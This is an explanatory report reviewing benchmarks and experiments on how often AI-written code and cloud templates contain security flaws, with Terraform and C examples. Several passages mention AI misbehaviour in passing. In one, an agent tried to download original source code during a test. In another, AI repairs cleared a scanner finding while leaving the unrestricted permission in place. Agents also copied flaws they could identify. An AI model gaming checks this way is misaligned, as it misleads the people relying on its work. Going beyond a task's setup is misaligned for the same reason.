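This mix of tasks almost guarantees that the average pass rate stays flat. Even if models always avoided SQL injection and weak cryptography, the average of the four rates would be only 57% unless they also improved on cross-site scripting and log injection. Veracode attributes the failures on those two to the need to follow a visitor's text through many parts of a program. But a model completing one function isn't shown the other parts, where the text may already have been cleaned. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a lack of caution, since a careful programmer would clean the text again to be sure.

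An average over models also gives a little-used model the same weight as one that millions of people use. The top models in Veracode's tests did much better than the average. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed 70–72% of the tasks in the spring update, and GPT-5.5 led the later report with 68%, while more than half of the models scored 50–53%.

Contrary to Veracode's conclusion, Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich state that newer generations of models produce fewer vulnerabilities, though still a significant number, citing AutoBaxBench and another benchmark that runs exploits. The best score on the original BaxBench backends rose from 35% for o3-mini to 60% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. About half of the working programs in the first study were exploitable, compared with roughly a quarter of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Part of this gain comes from a change to the test by Von Arx and colleagues, who left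 out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processor because many of these penalized programs over limits that the specification never set.

SecureVibeBench allows a cleaner comparison because the older and newer models were given the same tests. Averaged over three harnesses, the share of answers that were both correct and secure rose from 7.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 17.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.0% with GPT-4.1 to 13.3% with GPT-5. Better programming alone doesn't explain this, because Claude's working answers also became more likely to be secure. In two of the harnesses, around 40% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers worked and about 9% of all its answers were both working and secure, so fewer than a quarter of the working answers were secure. About half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working answers in SWE-agent were secure.

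SusVibes reports the opposite for one pair of models. On tasks that every model solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, against 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 tasks, depending on the harness, so the nine-point difference amounts to two or three tasks. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro was more secure.

Whether newer models write safer code depends on the benchmark. When researchers attacked working programs, the leading models of late 2025 did better than those of a year earlier, though a large share of their programs still had security holes. Veracode's average shows no improvement in newer models, but it depends heavily on two types of weakness.

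### Why published rates run from 10% to 90%

Studies report different rates of vulnerable code, and they differ more in their tests than in the models they cover. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) reports that Yan and colleagues found vulnerable code in 9.8% to 42.1% of answers, depending on the model. Blain and Noiseux put the figure at 48.4% to 62.4% for seven models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) found at least one flaw in 73% to 90% of the Python programs collected from seven tools of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 period.

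The choice of tasks alone can greatly change the measured rate of insecure code. Blain and Noiseux used 100 prompts in each of five categories. Their tool flagged 87% of the answers about integer arithmetic but only 25% of those about cryptography. With the categories weighted equally, the overall rate was 55.8%. A different mix could have given the same models any rate between 25% and 87%.

The method of detection matters at least as much. Blain and Noiseux ran several tools over the same 250 programs. Two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 7.6% of them, while the tool from their own company, Cobalt AI, flagged 64.8%. Much of the gap comes from one habit in C code:

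```
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This line reserves memory for `n` whole numbers. If `n` is huge, the multiplication can overflow and give a result that is too small. The program then reserves too little space and writes past the end of it. Cobalt's tool uses a mathematical solver to find a value of `n` that causes the overflow, and it found such proofs for 90 of the 250 programs. The researchers also triggered real failures with six of seven selected flaws.

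A proof of this kind shows that a dangerous value exists, but whether an attacker could supply that value depends on the rest of the program. The tool also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows at much smaller numbers than the 64-bit arithmetic of most servers. So 64.8% is probably too high as an estimate of exploitable programs. But 7.6% is too low, since the ordinary scanners missed nearly all of the overflows, including some that crashed real programs.

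A single default can also account for many of the flaws a study finds. In Morkonda and colleagues' study, 381 of the 995 flaws involved exposed information, and 69% of those occurred because the program started Flask, a popular Python framework, in debug mode. That mode gives a programmer an interactive console in the browser when an error occurs. On a public server, it can let a stranger run commands. The code still works in a test, so a user who has never heard of debug mode has no reason to turn it off. Amazon's CodeWhisperer did not turn it on in any of its 81 programs, and it had the lowest share of flawed programs, at 73%. The other tools could also have left it off without losing any feature the prompts asked for.

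Finally, studies treat broken programs differently. SWE-agent's run with Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes supports three different headlines:

- 88% of its answers were broken or insecure.
- 79% of its working answers were insecure.
- 45% of all its answers worked but were insecure.

The second figure matters most to someone who checks that a feature works and then publishes it. The third comes closest to the number of flaws per request, assuming people throw broken code away. A study that scans all the generated code, working or not, as Veracode does, may count flaws in functions too broken to use.

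| Study | What the model writes | What detects the flaw | Share insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode, 2026 report | One function | Veracode's scanner | 44% of all answers |
| Blain and Noiseux | A short program | Their company's tool | 56% of all answers |
| Morkonda and colleagues | A short Python program | A scanner and GPT-4o | 73–90% of all answers |
| Vero and colleagues | A backend | Exploits | About half of working answers |
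| von Arx and colleagues, best model | A backend | Stricter exploits | 57% of working answers |
| Zhao and colleagues, best agent | A feature in a real project | Security tests | 79% of working answers |
| Chen and colleagues, best agent | A change to a real project | Exploits and a scanner | 49% of working answers |

All of these tests use tasks where security mistakes are likely. Most ordinary requests don't involve such tasks, so the results don't show how often an ordinary request leads to a security flaw.

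### How much of this tests authorization

Most benchmarks don't test for access-control flaws, although these made up more than a quarter of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in live vibe-coded applications. Veracode tests for four types of weakness, none of which concerns authorization. SecureVibeBench covers only memory errors. The "authentication" category in Blain and Noiseux's study covers how programs store passwords and create login tokens. Morkonda and colleagues looked for two related flaws, missing logins and wrong permissions on files or other resources, but these accounted for only 25 of their 995 findings.

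SusVibes includes only a few tasks on broken access control. When Zhao and colleagues split these tasks by type of software, Gemini 2.5 Pro's secure share was 50%, 16.7% and 0% in three groups. Such results are expected when groups have only a handful of solved tasks, so they cannot support a ranking of models.

AutoBaxBench has the best coverage. Sun and colleagues selected 24 of its backends, and 14 of these come with an exploit for incorrect authorization, such as one user reaching another user's data. They favoured backends with many possible weaknesses, so the share in the full set may be lower.

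Even there, the test is easier than Nadia's situation. An authorization exploit can only test a rule that follows from the specification, and Nadia's prompt for a customer list contained no such rule. BaxBench programs also store their data in SQLite, a database that sits in a file next to the program. SQLite has no user accounts, grants or row-level security, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent sets these up. The tasks don't involve buckets or cloud permissions either, so researchers have to test AI-written templates for those separately. The rates in the table above are therefore weak evidence of how often AI leaves a hosted table or a bucket open.

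### The same task beside safe and unsafe code

A benchmark score doesn't show why a model chose an insecure design. To test whether the code already in the project is one reason, Sun and colleagues changed that code and kept the request identical.

In each of the 96 tasks in the web half of their study, an agent had to build one of the 24 backends in one of four frameworks. Neighbouring folders held up to five finished backends, unrelated to the new one except that they could have at least one of the same types of weakness. The researchers prepared two working versions of each neighbouring backend, one with its flaws and one with them repaired. In a third condition, there were no neighbouring backends.

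In the C and C++ half, agents had to fill a gap in OpenSC, software for smart cards, where the code should check that a value fits into the memory reserved for it. In both conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol read another file that did a similar job. The model included the check when that file contained one, but left it out when the researchers had removed it from the file, and the attack worked.

The score for each answer is a product of ones and zeros:

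score = works × resists attack 1 × resists attack 2 × …

Suppose an agent writes Nadia's customer list three times, and the test includes two attacks:

| Attempt | Works | Resists SQL injection | Blocks strangers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pass-and-secure rate is the average score, here one in three. If two out of three attempts succeeded beside safe neighbours and only one did beside unsafe neighbours, the effect would be 33 percentage points. Broken programs also score zero, so a drop in the rate can partly reflect code that doesn't work, as well as insecure code.

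The study's two headline effects, 3.4 and 35.4 points, come from different comparisons:

| Tasks | Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Web backends | Unsafe neighbours against none | 3.4 points lower |
| Web backends | Safe neighbours against none | 4.4 points higher |
| Web backends | Unsafe neighbours against safe ones | 7.8 points lower |
| C and C++ projects | Unsafe similar code against safe | 35.4 points lower |

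The C and C++ tasks have no "none" row, because an agent cannot fill a gap in a project without the project. The fair comparison is therefore 7.8 points for the backend tasks against 35.4 for C and C++. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger in C and C++ because the agent has to read the surrounding code, whereas it could ignore the neighbouring backends. The choice of tasks probably also contributes, because the researchers kept only gaps with closely similar code elsewhere in the project, and then attacked the flaw that the agent could copy from that code. Many everyday changes have no similar code nearby.

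The 3.4-point effect is small enough to require caution. Each agent wrote 288 backends per condition, so the drops, from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3, amount to between six and 13 programs. Chance could produce a difference of that size for any one agent. The pattern across agents is more convincing, because all three did worse beside unsafe neighbours and better beside safe ones. Both effects also grew with the number of neighbours when agents were told to follow the existing style.

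The C and C++ result is more certain. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%, with 100 answers in each condition, and the smallest gap for any of the five models was 25 points. The models may have seen these public projects in training, but that cannot easily explain the gap, because any memory of them was available in both conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to download the original source code in half of its runs, but failed because the network was off.

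The agents picked up particular insecure patterns from neighbouring code rather than writing less secure code in general. Neighbouring flaws of types that could not occur in the new backend made little consistent difference. When the flaws were of types that could occur there, the largest increases were in badly protected credentials, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, but not in authorization flaws.

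### What instructions changed

Sun and colleagues also added a sentence or two to the request. One version told agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code, as many companies' instructions do. This made agents copy both safe and unsafe code more. GLM 5.3's loss beside unsafe code doubled to nine points, while safe code nearby helped all three agents more than it had without the instruction. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code grew for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points.

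Another version warned agents to be careful with existing code and not to repeat its bugs. In the C and C++ projects, this narrowed the gap for every model. In the web tasks, the warning brought Claude Opus 5 back to the score it had without neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat and did not help GPT-5.6 Sol. Safe neighbours also helped less with this warning than with the instruction to follow the existing style. The agents seem to have relied less on all the surrounding code rather than separating good patterns from bad ones.

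A general request to follow good security practice, without any mention of the existing code, had the broadest effect. It substantially raised the scores of all three agents, even when there was no neighbouring code. With this request, GPT-5.6 Sol solved every C and C++ task securely beside safe code, but only 68% beside unsafe code. With either kind of warning, the five models still scored 11 to 32 points lower beside unsafe code than beside safe code.

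### Knowing the flaw and writing it anyway

A lack of knowledge explains only some of these flaws. When agents reviewed faulty C and C++ answers in Sun and colleagues' study, they named the specific bug in 69.9% of them on average, not counting general warnings. Of the three agents tested, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lowest (64.2%) and GPT-6 Astra highest (75.8%). Blain and Noiseux got a similar result with older models and a different kind of test, in which the models identified 70 of 89 (78.7%) of their own proven flaws.

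In both studies, the models answered this question only for code known to be faulty. The results don't show how often the models would have reported bugs in sound code, so having a model review its own code may be less useful in practice than the 70% figure suggests. They do show that the models could often have avoided the flaw using information they already had.

In a separate conversation, Sun and colleagues asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases the agents pointed to similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence because the model may make it up afterwards, but the experiment supports this account, since changing only that other code changed the result.

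Veracode offers a different explanation, that models learn insecure defaults from old public code, and suspects this is why they passed only 29% of its Java tasks. This is plausible, but Veracode hasn't tested it by changing the training data. The two explanations are compatible. An agent starting an empty project has only its training and the request to work from, and Sun and colleagues' agents wrote insecure backends in empty projects too. Because a single sentence about security greatly improved their work, many of those defaults must come from what the agents treat as part of the job when nobody mentions security.

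The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether agents copy flaws more readily than programmers do. Programmers also imitate the code around them, and most companies want them to. The study does show that an agent's defaults depend on the codebase it works in. Nadia's new application has no old code to copy, so her risks come from what her prompt leaves out and how her hosting platform is set up. In a company with a large codebase, the same agent may write safer code than you would expect from its benchmark score if the existing code is sound, or repeat an old mistake in every new feature if it isn't.

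## AI-written cloud configuration compared with human templates

*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of AI-written and human-written cloud settings. Shaw ran the same scanners over both and counted about 3.5 times as many findings per cloud resource in the AI-written templates. A finding is not always a vulnerability, though, as a very short template shows.

### A template for one bucket

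Suppose Nadia's agent needs somewhere to keep her database backups and writes this Terraform file:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "backups" {
  bucket = "nadia-backups"
}
```

The first line declares a resource, Terraform's term for one thing the cloud provider should create. Its type is `aws_s3_bucket`, and other parts of the file can refer to it by the nickname `backups`. The second line sets the bucket's real name at AWS. When the agent runs `terraform apply`, Terraform creates the bucket.

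The bucket is private even though no line restricts who may read its contents, because nothing in this file grants access to outsiders and AWS now blocks public access by default. Terraform users used to add a line marking a bucket as private. According to *Notice* (2022), posted by the GitHub user ewbankkit on the project page of Terraform's AWS software, they can probably delete that line, because the new defaults already restrict public access.

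Scanners flag the file anyway. Checkov, a widely used open-source scanner, has rules for all of these omissions:

| Missing from the template | What it means for Nadia |
|---|---|
| A public-access block | Nothing changes on a new bucket, because AWS switches the block on |
| Versioning, which keeps old copies of changed files | She can't recover a backup that someone overwrites |
| Access logs | After a leak, she may not be able to tell who downloaded what |
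| Copies in a second region | She may lose access to her backups if one region fails |
| Event notifications | No program gets a message when a file changes |

The omitted settings are optional hardening that limits the damage from a later mistake or helps the owner recover, and leaving them out does not let a stranger read a backup.

Severity labels don't reliably separate missing hardening from exposure. The scanner Trivy has a low-severity rule for buckets without a declared public access block, described in Aqua Security's *Specify Public Access Block*. But a copy of Trivy's test output hosted by Quad4 shows a second, high-severity finding for the same omission, because nothing in the file blocks public ACLs. Aqua Security's *S3 Buckets not publicly accessible through ACL* gives the same high rating to buckets that an ACL has actually opened to the public.

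Some rules also rest on an outdated default. Palo Alto Networks' *S3 Bucket does not have public access blocks misconfiguration detected in code* flags a missing block on the grounds that it "defaults to False". That was true of buckets created from templates until April 2023. Similarly, AWS now encrypts new files in S3 by default, so a finding about missing encryption doesn't necessarily mean that the files are stored unencrypted.

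Declaring the block still has some value because Terraform restores it if someone switches it off by hand. The block also protects older buckets that never got the new default.

To expose Nadia's backups, the agent would have to add something like this:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block" "backups" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.backups.id
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_policy" "backups" {
  bucket     = aws_s3_bucket.backups.id
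  policy     = file("public-policy.json")
  depends_on = [aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block.backups]
}
```

The first resource removes the existing protection, although it looks as if it adds some. AWS's default applies when a template declares no block, but once a template declares one, any switch it leaves out is off, as a copy of the Terraform documentation at OpenFabr notes for public ACLs. An empty block is therefore less safe than no block. The second resource attaches the policy from Nadia's earlier example, which lets anyone download every file, and `depends_on` makes Terraform wait until the first resource has removed the protection.

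Human programmers have made the same mistake. In AWS CDK, Amazon's tool for defining cloud resources in ordinary programming languages, setting one of the four switches used to turn off any others the developer hadn't mentioned. The CDK change *fix(s3): updating blockPublicAccess to enable default true settings (under feature flag)* records the fix.

Models that imitate old public examples are now more likely to cause an error than a leak. Before 2023, adding the line `acl = "public-read"` let anyone list a bucket's files. AWS now rejects that line on new buckets, and ewbankkit's working replacement needs three additional resources.

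### The same scanners on both sides

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 scenarios written in ordinary language. Sixty involve a single service, such as a storage bucket or a server, and 40 describe larger systems with networks, databases and user permissions. Shaw gave them to nine models from six vendors, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shaw also ran two of the models in additional reasoning modes, for a total of 12 model configurations.

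Each request was a single message, and the model had no chance to test its result. The standing instructions were to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code, and they did not mention security. The models completed 1,196 of the 1,200 requested templates. The other four were too long to finish.

Shaw scanned all of them with Checkov, Trivy and KICS, which together produced 38,803 findings. Shaw then scanned 634 human-written templates with the same tools and settings, so any bias in the rules should affect both sets, at least where their contents are similar.

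The main measure is vulnerability density, the total number of findings from all three scanners divided by the number of resources in the file. A raw count would favor models that write very little. For example, Microsoft's small model phi3 had the fewest findings in the study, but it produced almost no infrastructure that the software could read.

Density falls as files get larger, as it did with the applications in Deng and colleagues' audit. In the human templates it drops from 4.51 findings per resource in files with one resource to 1.10 in files with 20 or more. A model that matched people exactly at every size, but wrote only large files, would look four times as safe as a person who wrote only small ones. The models' answers to simple scenarios averaged about three resources and those to complex ones about 50, against 5.3 for the human files. Shaw therefore compared files with similar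 numbers of resources:

| Resources in the file | AI density as a multiple of human density |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (could be chance) |

With all file sizes combined, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. Shaw infers from this narrow range that switching to another model would not help much, and suggests that all the models learned permissive settings from public code. Shaw also argues that people are least likely to review small files carefully, where the gap is widest, because something like a five-line bucket definition looks obviously correct.

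### Why the smallest files look worst

The overall ratio of 3.5 depends heavily on files with one resource. No other size group has a ratio above 2.4, so if the overall ratio is a weighted average of the group ratios, one-resource files must account for at least 44% of the weight.

This result is also the hardest to take at face value. The human templates had 4.51 findings per resource, and 4.9 times that is about 22. Three lines of configuration can't contain 22 separate dangerous mistakes, so some of the findings must overlap. The scanners' findings are added together, and one omission can trigger several rules.

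A counting error probably explains part of the difference. Shaw's software counted an average of 23 resources in the AI's Terraform files but only 0.9 in its CloudFormation files (AWS's own template format) and 1.15 in its files for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many servers. Shaw warns that these low counts inflate density, so the formats can't be compared with one another. But at least 163 of the 999 templates in the size-matched comparison by prompt type must be in formats other than Terraform, because the study has only 836 Terraform templates. If a file has five resources and the software counts one, the file goes in the one-resource group with five times its true density. The human files in the formats that CloudFormation and Kubernetes use averaged about seven counted resources, so the error seems to have affected mainly the AI's files.

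There is still a gap among Terraform files alone, where AI-written files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and human-written ones 2.75, a ratio of 1.7. This comparison doesn't match files by size, and the AI-written files had about ten times as many resources. Larger files tend to have fewer findings per resource, so the ratio would probably be higher if the files were matched by size.

Matching files by number of resources also doesn't control for the type of resource. A person's one-resource file might contain a web address record, which scanners have few rules for, while the AI's contains a storage bucket, which they have many rules for. Shaw designed the simple scenarios around security decisions, so the AI's files probably contain more of the heavily checked types. Hardening also changes the size of a file. In Terraform, a public-access block, versioning and logging are each a separate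 resource, so Nadia's bucket would take one resource when bare and four when hardened, and only the bare version could be in the one-resource group.

Shaw breaks the findings down by severity only for the AI's templates. Trivy and KICS rated 3% of their findings on those templates as critical, 15% as high and half as low or informational. (The free version of Checkov gives no severity ratings.) The study therefore can't show whether the AI left more resources exposed than people did or only left out more hardening.

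Most of the AI's templates would not have worked as written. Only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a structural check, compared with 5% to 8% of those from the small open models. An agent that can run such a check would revise its template before creating any cloud resources, and the revision might have more or fewer flaws.

### What the prompts requested

The first version of Shaw's paper described the prompts as specifying only function. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), the independent researcher Chauhan examined the released data and found that most of the prompts also specified a security state. One scenario, for instance, called for a server with a public address and an open port for remote login. A configuration that meets this request will produce a security finding, even though the model followed an instruction rather than introducing an insecure default.

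Shaw confirmed the error, corrected the paper and sorted the prompts by a fixed set of rules. Chauhan had sorted them by a different set:

| What the prompt specifies | Prompts, Shaw | Density relative to human, Shaw | Prompts, Chauhan | Density relative to human, Chauhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
| A secure state | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| Function alone | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |

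Only the last row shows what models do with functional prompts, which don't mention security. The models compare worst with people on these prompts under Shaw's classification and best under Chauhan's. The two agreed on 75 of the 100 scenarios and disagreed mostly about complex prompts that could fit either category, such as a system with private connections and a public entrance. There are so few functional prompts that moving a handful between groups is enough to reverse the order. The row covers 149 templates under one classification and 103 under the other, spread over 12 configurations, so Shaw makes no claim about the models' unprompted defaults.

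The gap remains under either classification of which prompts requested an insecure state. Without those prompts, every configuration still has a higher density than the human templates, at 2.40 to 3.87 times the human figure under Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times under Chauhan's. For files with one resource, the ratio rises from 4.9 to 5.45.

Prompts that requested exposure had a ratio of about 3.7, close to the overall 3.5, and prompts that requested a secure state still produced two to three times the density of findings in human templates. If the findings mostly reflected real exposure, the ratio should be clearly higher for prompts that requested it. The pattern fits templates that resemble Nadia's bare bucket, with the same hardening missing whatever the prompt specified.

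Experts may not agree on which configuration tasks involve security decisions. Shaw had three cloud-security practitioners score a sample of the scenarios, and their agreement on whether a scenario meaningfully tested security was barely better than chance.

### Two scanners, two verdicts

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) varied how much each prompt included about security, which makes it a better test of unprompted behaviour. It tested three commercial models and four smaller open ones on 17 AWS scenarios about buckets, encryption keys and private networks.

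The prompts for each scenario had three levels of detail. The basic prompt described only the task, the next added general guidelines such as encrypting data and blocking public access, and the most detailed listed individual scanner rules and the settings needed to satisfy them. Half of the prompts at every level also included a secure example, which made little difference to security. Each of the seven models attempted every prompt five times, producing 3,570 templates in total.

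A template passed Checkov only if it broke none of that scanner's AWS rules. It passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or above. The team scored only templates that Terraform accepted as valid:

| Model | Passed Trivy, no mention of security | Passed Trivy, general guidelines | Passed Trivy, detailed rules | Passed Checkov, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 (92.5%) | 31 of 134 (23.1%) |
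| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 (79.2%) | 2 of 106 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 (16.4%) | 2 of 146 (1.4%) |

(The model listed as Claude Opus 4 was, according to its identifier in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5.)

Claude's pass rates of 23.1% on Checkov and 92.5% on Trivy describe the same 134 templates. Each rate is the share of templates with a clean result, so a template that broke only one Checkov rule counts as a failure. Ninety-three of Claude's templates passed Trivy and failed Checkov, and no template by any model did the reverse. With the detailed prompts, the most common Checkov failures across all seven models were missing event notifications on buckets (583 times), missing copies in a second region (534) and missing network traffic logs (229). The first has little to do with security, and none of the three gives outsiders access.

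A company could therefore quote either number as the share of secure templates. Every scanner-based figure, including Veracode's pass rates for application code, depends on the list of rules and on how many failures the researchers allow. The rules also cover some types of flaw more than others. In Checkov's own test cases for AWS templates, Chauhan found that 29% of the rule violations concerned missing encryption and 4% public exposure. Those test cases don't show how often people make each mistake, but they give a rough idea of what a raw total will mostly contain. Running the same tools on human templates, as Shaw did, removes some of the problem, but a count of missing hardening still doesn't show how many resources are exposed.

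Cloud configuration can pass a security scan and still be insecure. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) describes AI repairs that cleared a Checkov finding about permissions but left the unrestricted permission in place.

When the prompt didn't mention security, only 11 templates by the three commercial models passed Trivy, and none passed Checkov. This is weaker evidence of insecure defaults than it looks, because Nadia's three-line template would also fail both tests even though her bucket is private. The low pass rate shows that the models seldom add explicit hardening unless asked, but not that they leave data open.

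Security instructions can make AI-written configurations more secure. General guidelines alone raised Claude's Trivy passes from 4 to 105, and a single sentence about security similarly improved the agents' backends in Sun and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-5.4 passed Trivy less often with the detailed rules than with the general ones. According to Vargas and colleagues, the extra detail led it to add encrypted logs that depended on other resources in ways Trivy could not resolve. Neither level of detail made much difference to the four open models, which each passed Trivy at most six times.

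Vargas and colleagues tested no human-written templates, so their study can't show whether a person given the same basic prompt would have added more hardening. Shaw included human-written templates but few prompts that asked only for functionality. Neither study created any of the cloud resources defined in the configurations.

### Are the 634 human templates typical?

Shaw's human templates all come from three public repositories of reference and production-style infrastructure. Shaw acknowledges that many are curated examples and that nobody wrote them for the benchmark's scenarios. People who publish examples for others to copy may take more care than a developer in a hurry, which would make the AI look worse than it should. But they may also leave out hardening to keep an example short, which would make the AI look better than it should. Shaw doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger.

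The number of repositories also matters, because if a maintainer adds logging to every bucket in a project, that one decision affects hundreds of files. The 634 templates are therefore weaker evidence about people in general than 634 files by unrelated people would be. The statistical tests compare individual files and don't account for this.

Larger collections of human code contain many permissive patterns. Rahman, Parnin and Williams first examined 1,726 scripts for Puppet, a tool that configures servers, and identified seven "security smells", or recurring patterns that hint at a weakness. A follow-up, *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019), scanned 50,323 scripts for two similar tools and found 46,600 smells, including 7,849 hard-coded passwords. Not every smell is a flaw, since one type is a suspicious comment.

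The list of smells later grew to nine. One of them, binding a service to the address 0.0.0.0, is similar to a bad cloud setting. *GLITCH* (2022) explains that it can allow connections from every network. A programmer might choose that address because it makes the service reachable at once, just as Nadia's agent might open a table to clear an error.

Alsaid and colleagues cite a survey by Vo and colleagues in which 84.5% of Terraform repositories gave administrator rights to someone or something by default. A repository counts if it does this anywhere, so the figure doesn't measure how many individual permissions were too broad. Verdet and colleagues scanned 812 Terraform projects and found that security practices varied considerably between cloud providers. According to Vargas and colleagues, the rules that the AI-written templates broke most often in their study are also among those that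 real projects commonly break, so people leave out much of the same hardening.

These surveys cannot replace Shaw's baseline because they count different things with different tools, but they do give a reason to suspect that ordinary human templates are worse than published reference ones. If ordinary templates had twice as many findings per resource as Shaw's sample from those three repositories at every size, the overall gap would shrink from 3.5 times to 1.75 times. The gap would disappear if they had 3.5 times as many.

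## Experiments in which developers work with and without an assistant

The comparison of cloud templates set AI-written files against files that unrelated people had written for other purposes. Researchers can avoid that problem by giving similar people the same task, letting only some of them use an assistant, and counting the flaws in each group's work. Five experiments have tested security this way. The three early ones, from 2022 and 2023, each reached a different conclusion.

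### The early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave short programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. Thirty-three could use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. Two people then rated each answer by hand. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the answers was fully secure with Codex:

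| Task | Secure with Codex | Secure without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Some of the insecure answers resulted directly from the code libraries Codex chose. For signing messages, it often suggested libraries described as insecure in their own documentation.

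The paper's summary calls the code written with Codex "significantly less secure", but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by luck alone, is below 0.05. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and allowed for people's experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with Codex, but the p-value was 0.056. One of the results for single tasks is also doubtful. The text reports SQL injection flaws in 36% of database answers with Codex and 7% without, a significant difference. The paper's table gives the second figure as 21%, which is three people out of 14 instead of one, and would mean the difference was not significant.

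In *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022), 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C over two weeks. Half got suggestions from a weaker Codex model. Three researchers read all the code without knowing which group it came from. The team tested whether the assistant raised the number of severe flaws per line by more than 10%, the most they would accept. They could rule out an increase that large for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that passed their tests (p = 0.06).

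Students with the assistant averaged up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line than students without it. Among functions that passed, they averaged slightly more severe flaws per function, at 2.24 against 2.14. They also finished more of the work, with 204 compiling functions against 139, so their code contained more severe flaws in total, 451 against 290, although the two groups made mistakes at about the same rate. Students in the assisted group typed 60% of their lines themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the group's flaws.

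*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) describes an experiment in which 25 people, nearly all students, solved two problems in C, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. The researchers told them to write secure code, then checked each working solution for a list of possible flaws and scored it from 0 (all present) to 100 (none). On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, the median was 54 with Copilot and 42 without.

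The claim that Copilot helps with difficult work is based on 18 solutions. Average scores on the harder problem with and without Copilot differ by less than one flaw out of a possible 12, and chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote the more secure solution with Copilot and nine without it.

### Freelancers with free and paid Gemini

The largest of the experiments is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), by Jost, Horstmann and colleagues. They hired freelance developers through Upwork and analysed results from 159 of them, in three groups of 53. One group worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini, and one with the paid version. Everyone built the same small web application in Python, in which users register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers asked all participants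 to pay attention to security.

Two researchers checked each application for five flaws and gave it a point for each one it avoided. They scored only the 138 applications that worked:

| | No AI (47) | Free Gemini (41) | Paid Gemini (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
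| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Mean score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

The differences in mean score were not significant (p = 0.077). The difference between the paid version and no AI came closest to significance (p = 0.065). One of the paper's tables gives p = 0.025 for the same comparison, but that figure is not adjusted for testing three pairs of groups, which makes a chance finding more likely.

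The clearest improvement was in password storage. A safe application stores only a scrambled form of each password, so a thief who copies the database can't read the passwords. Without AI, 19 of 47 applications failed to do this properly, compared with 17 of 91 built with either version of Gemini. Jost and colleagues did not test individual flaws for statistical significance, but a standard test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.01. The improvement is therefore probably real, although it is the largest of five, which makes a low p-value more likely to arise by chance.

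Vulnerability to cross-site request forgery hardly changed. In this attack, a malicious web page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site, for example to delete all of the visitor's links. Flask, the framework in this experiment, leaves protection to an add-on, and applications work without it. Only four of the 159 developers mentioned any measures against the attack.

Programming experience had a significant effect, but the paper gives two sizes for it. One standard deviation of extra experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to one sentence in the text, but by 1.23 according to the table and a later sentence ("by 23%"). The table's figure is safer to use because it agrees with the rest of the published model. At that size, a developer with a 36% chance of avoiding a given flaw would have about a 41% chance with five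 more years of experience.

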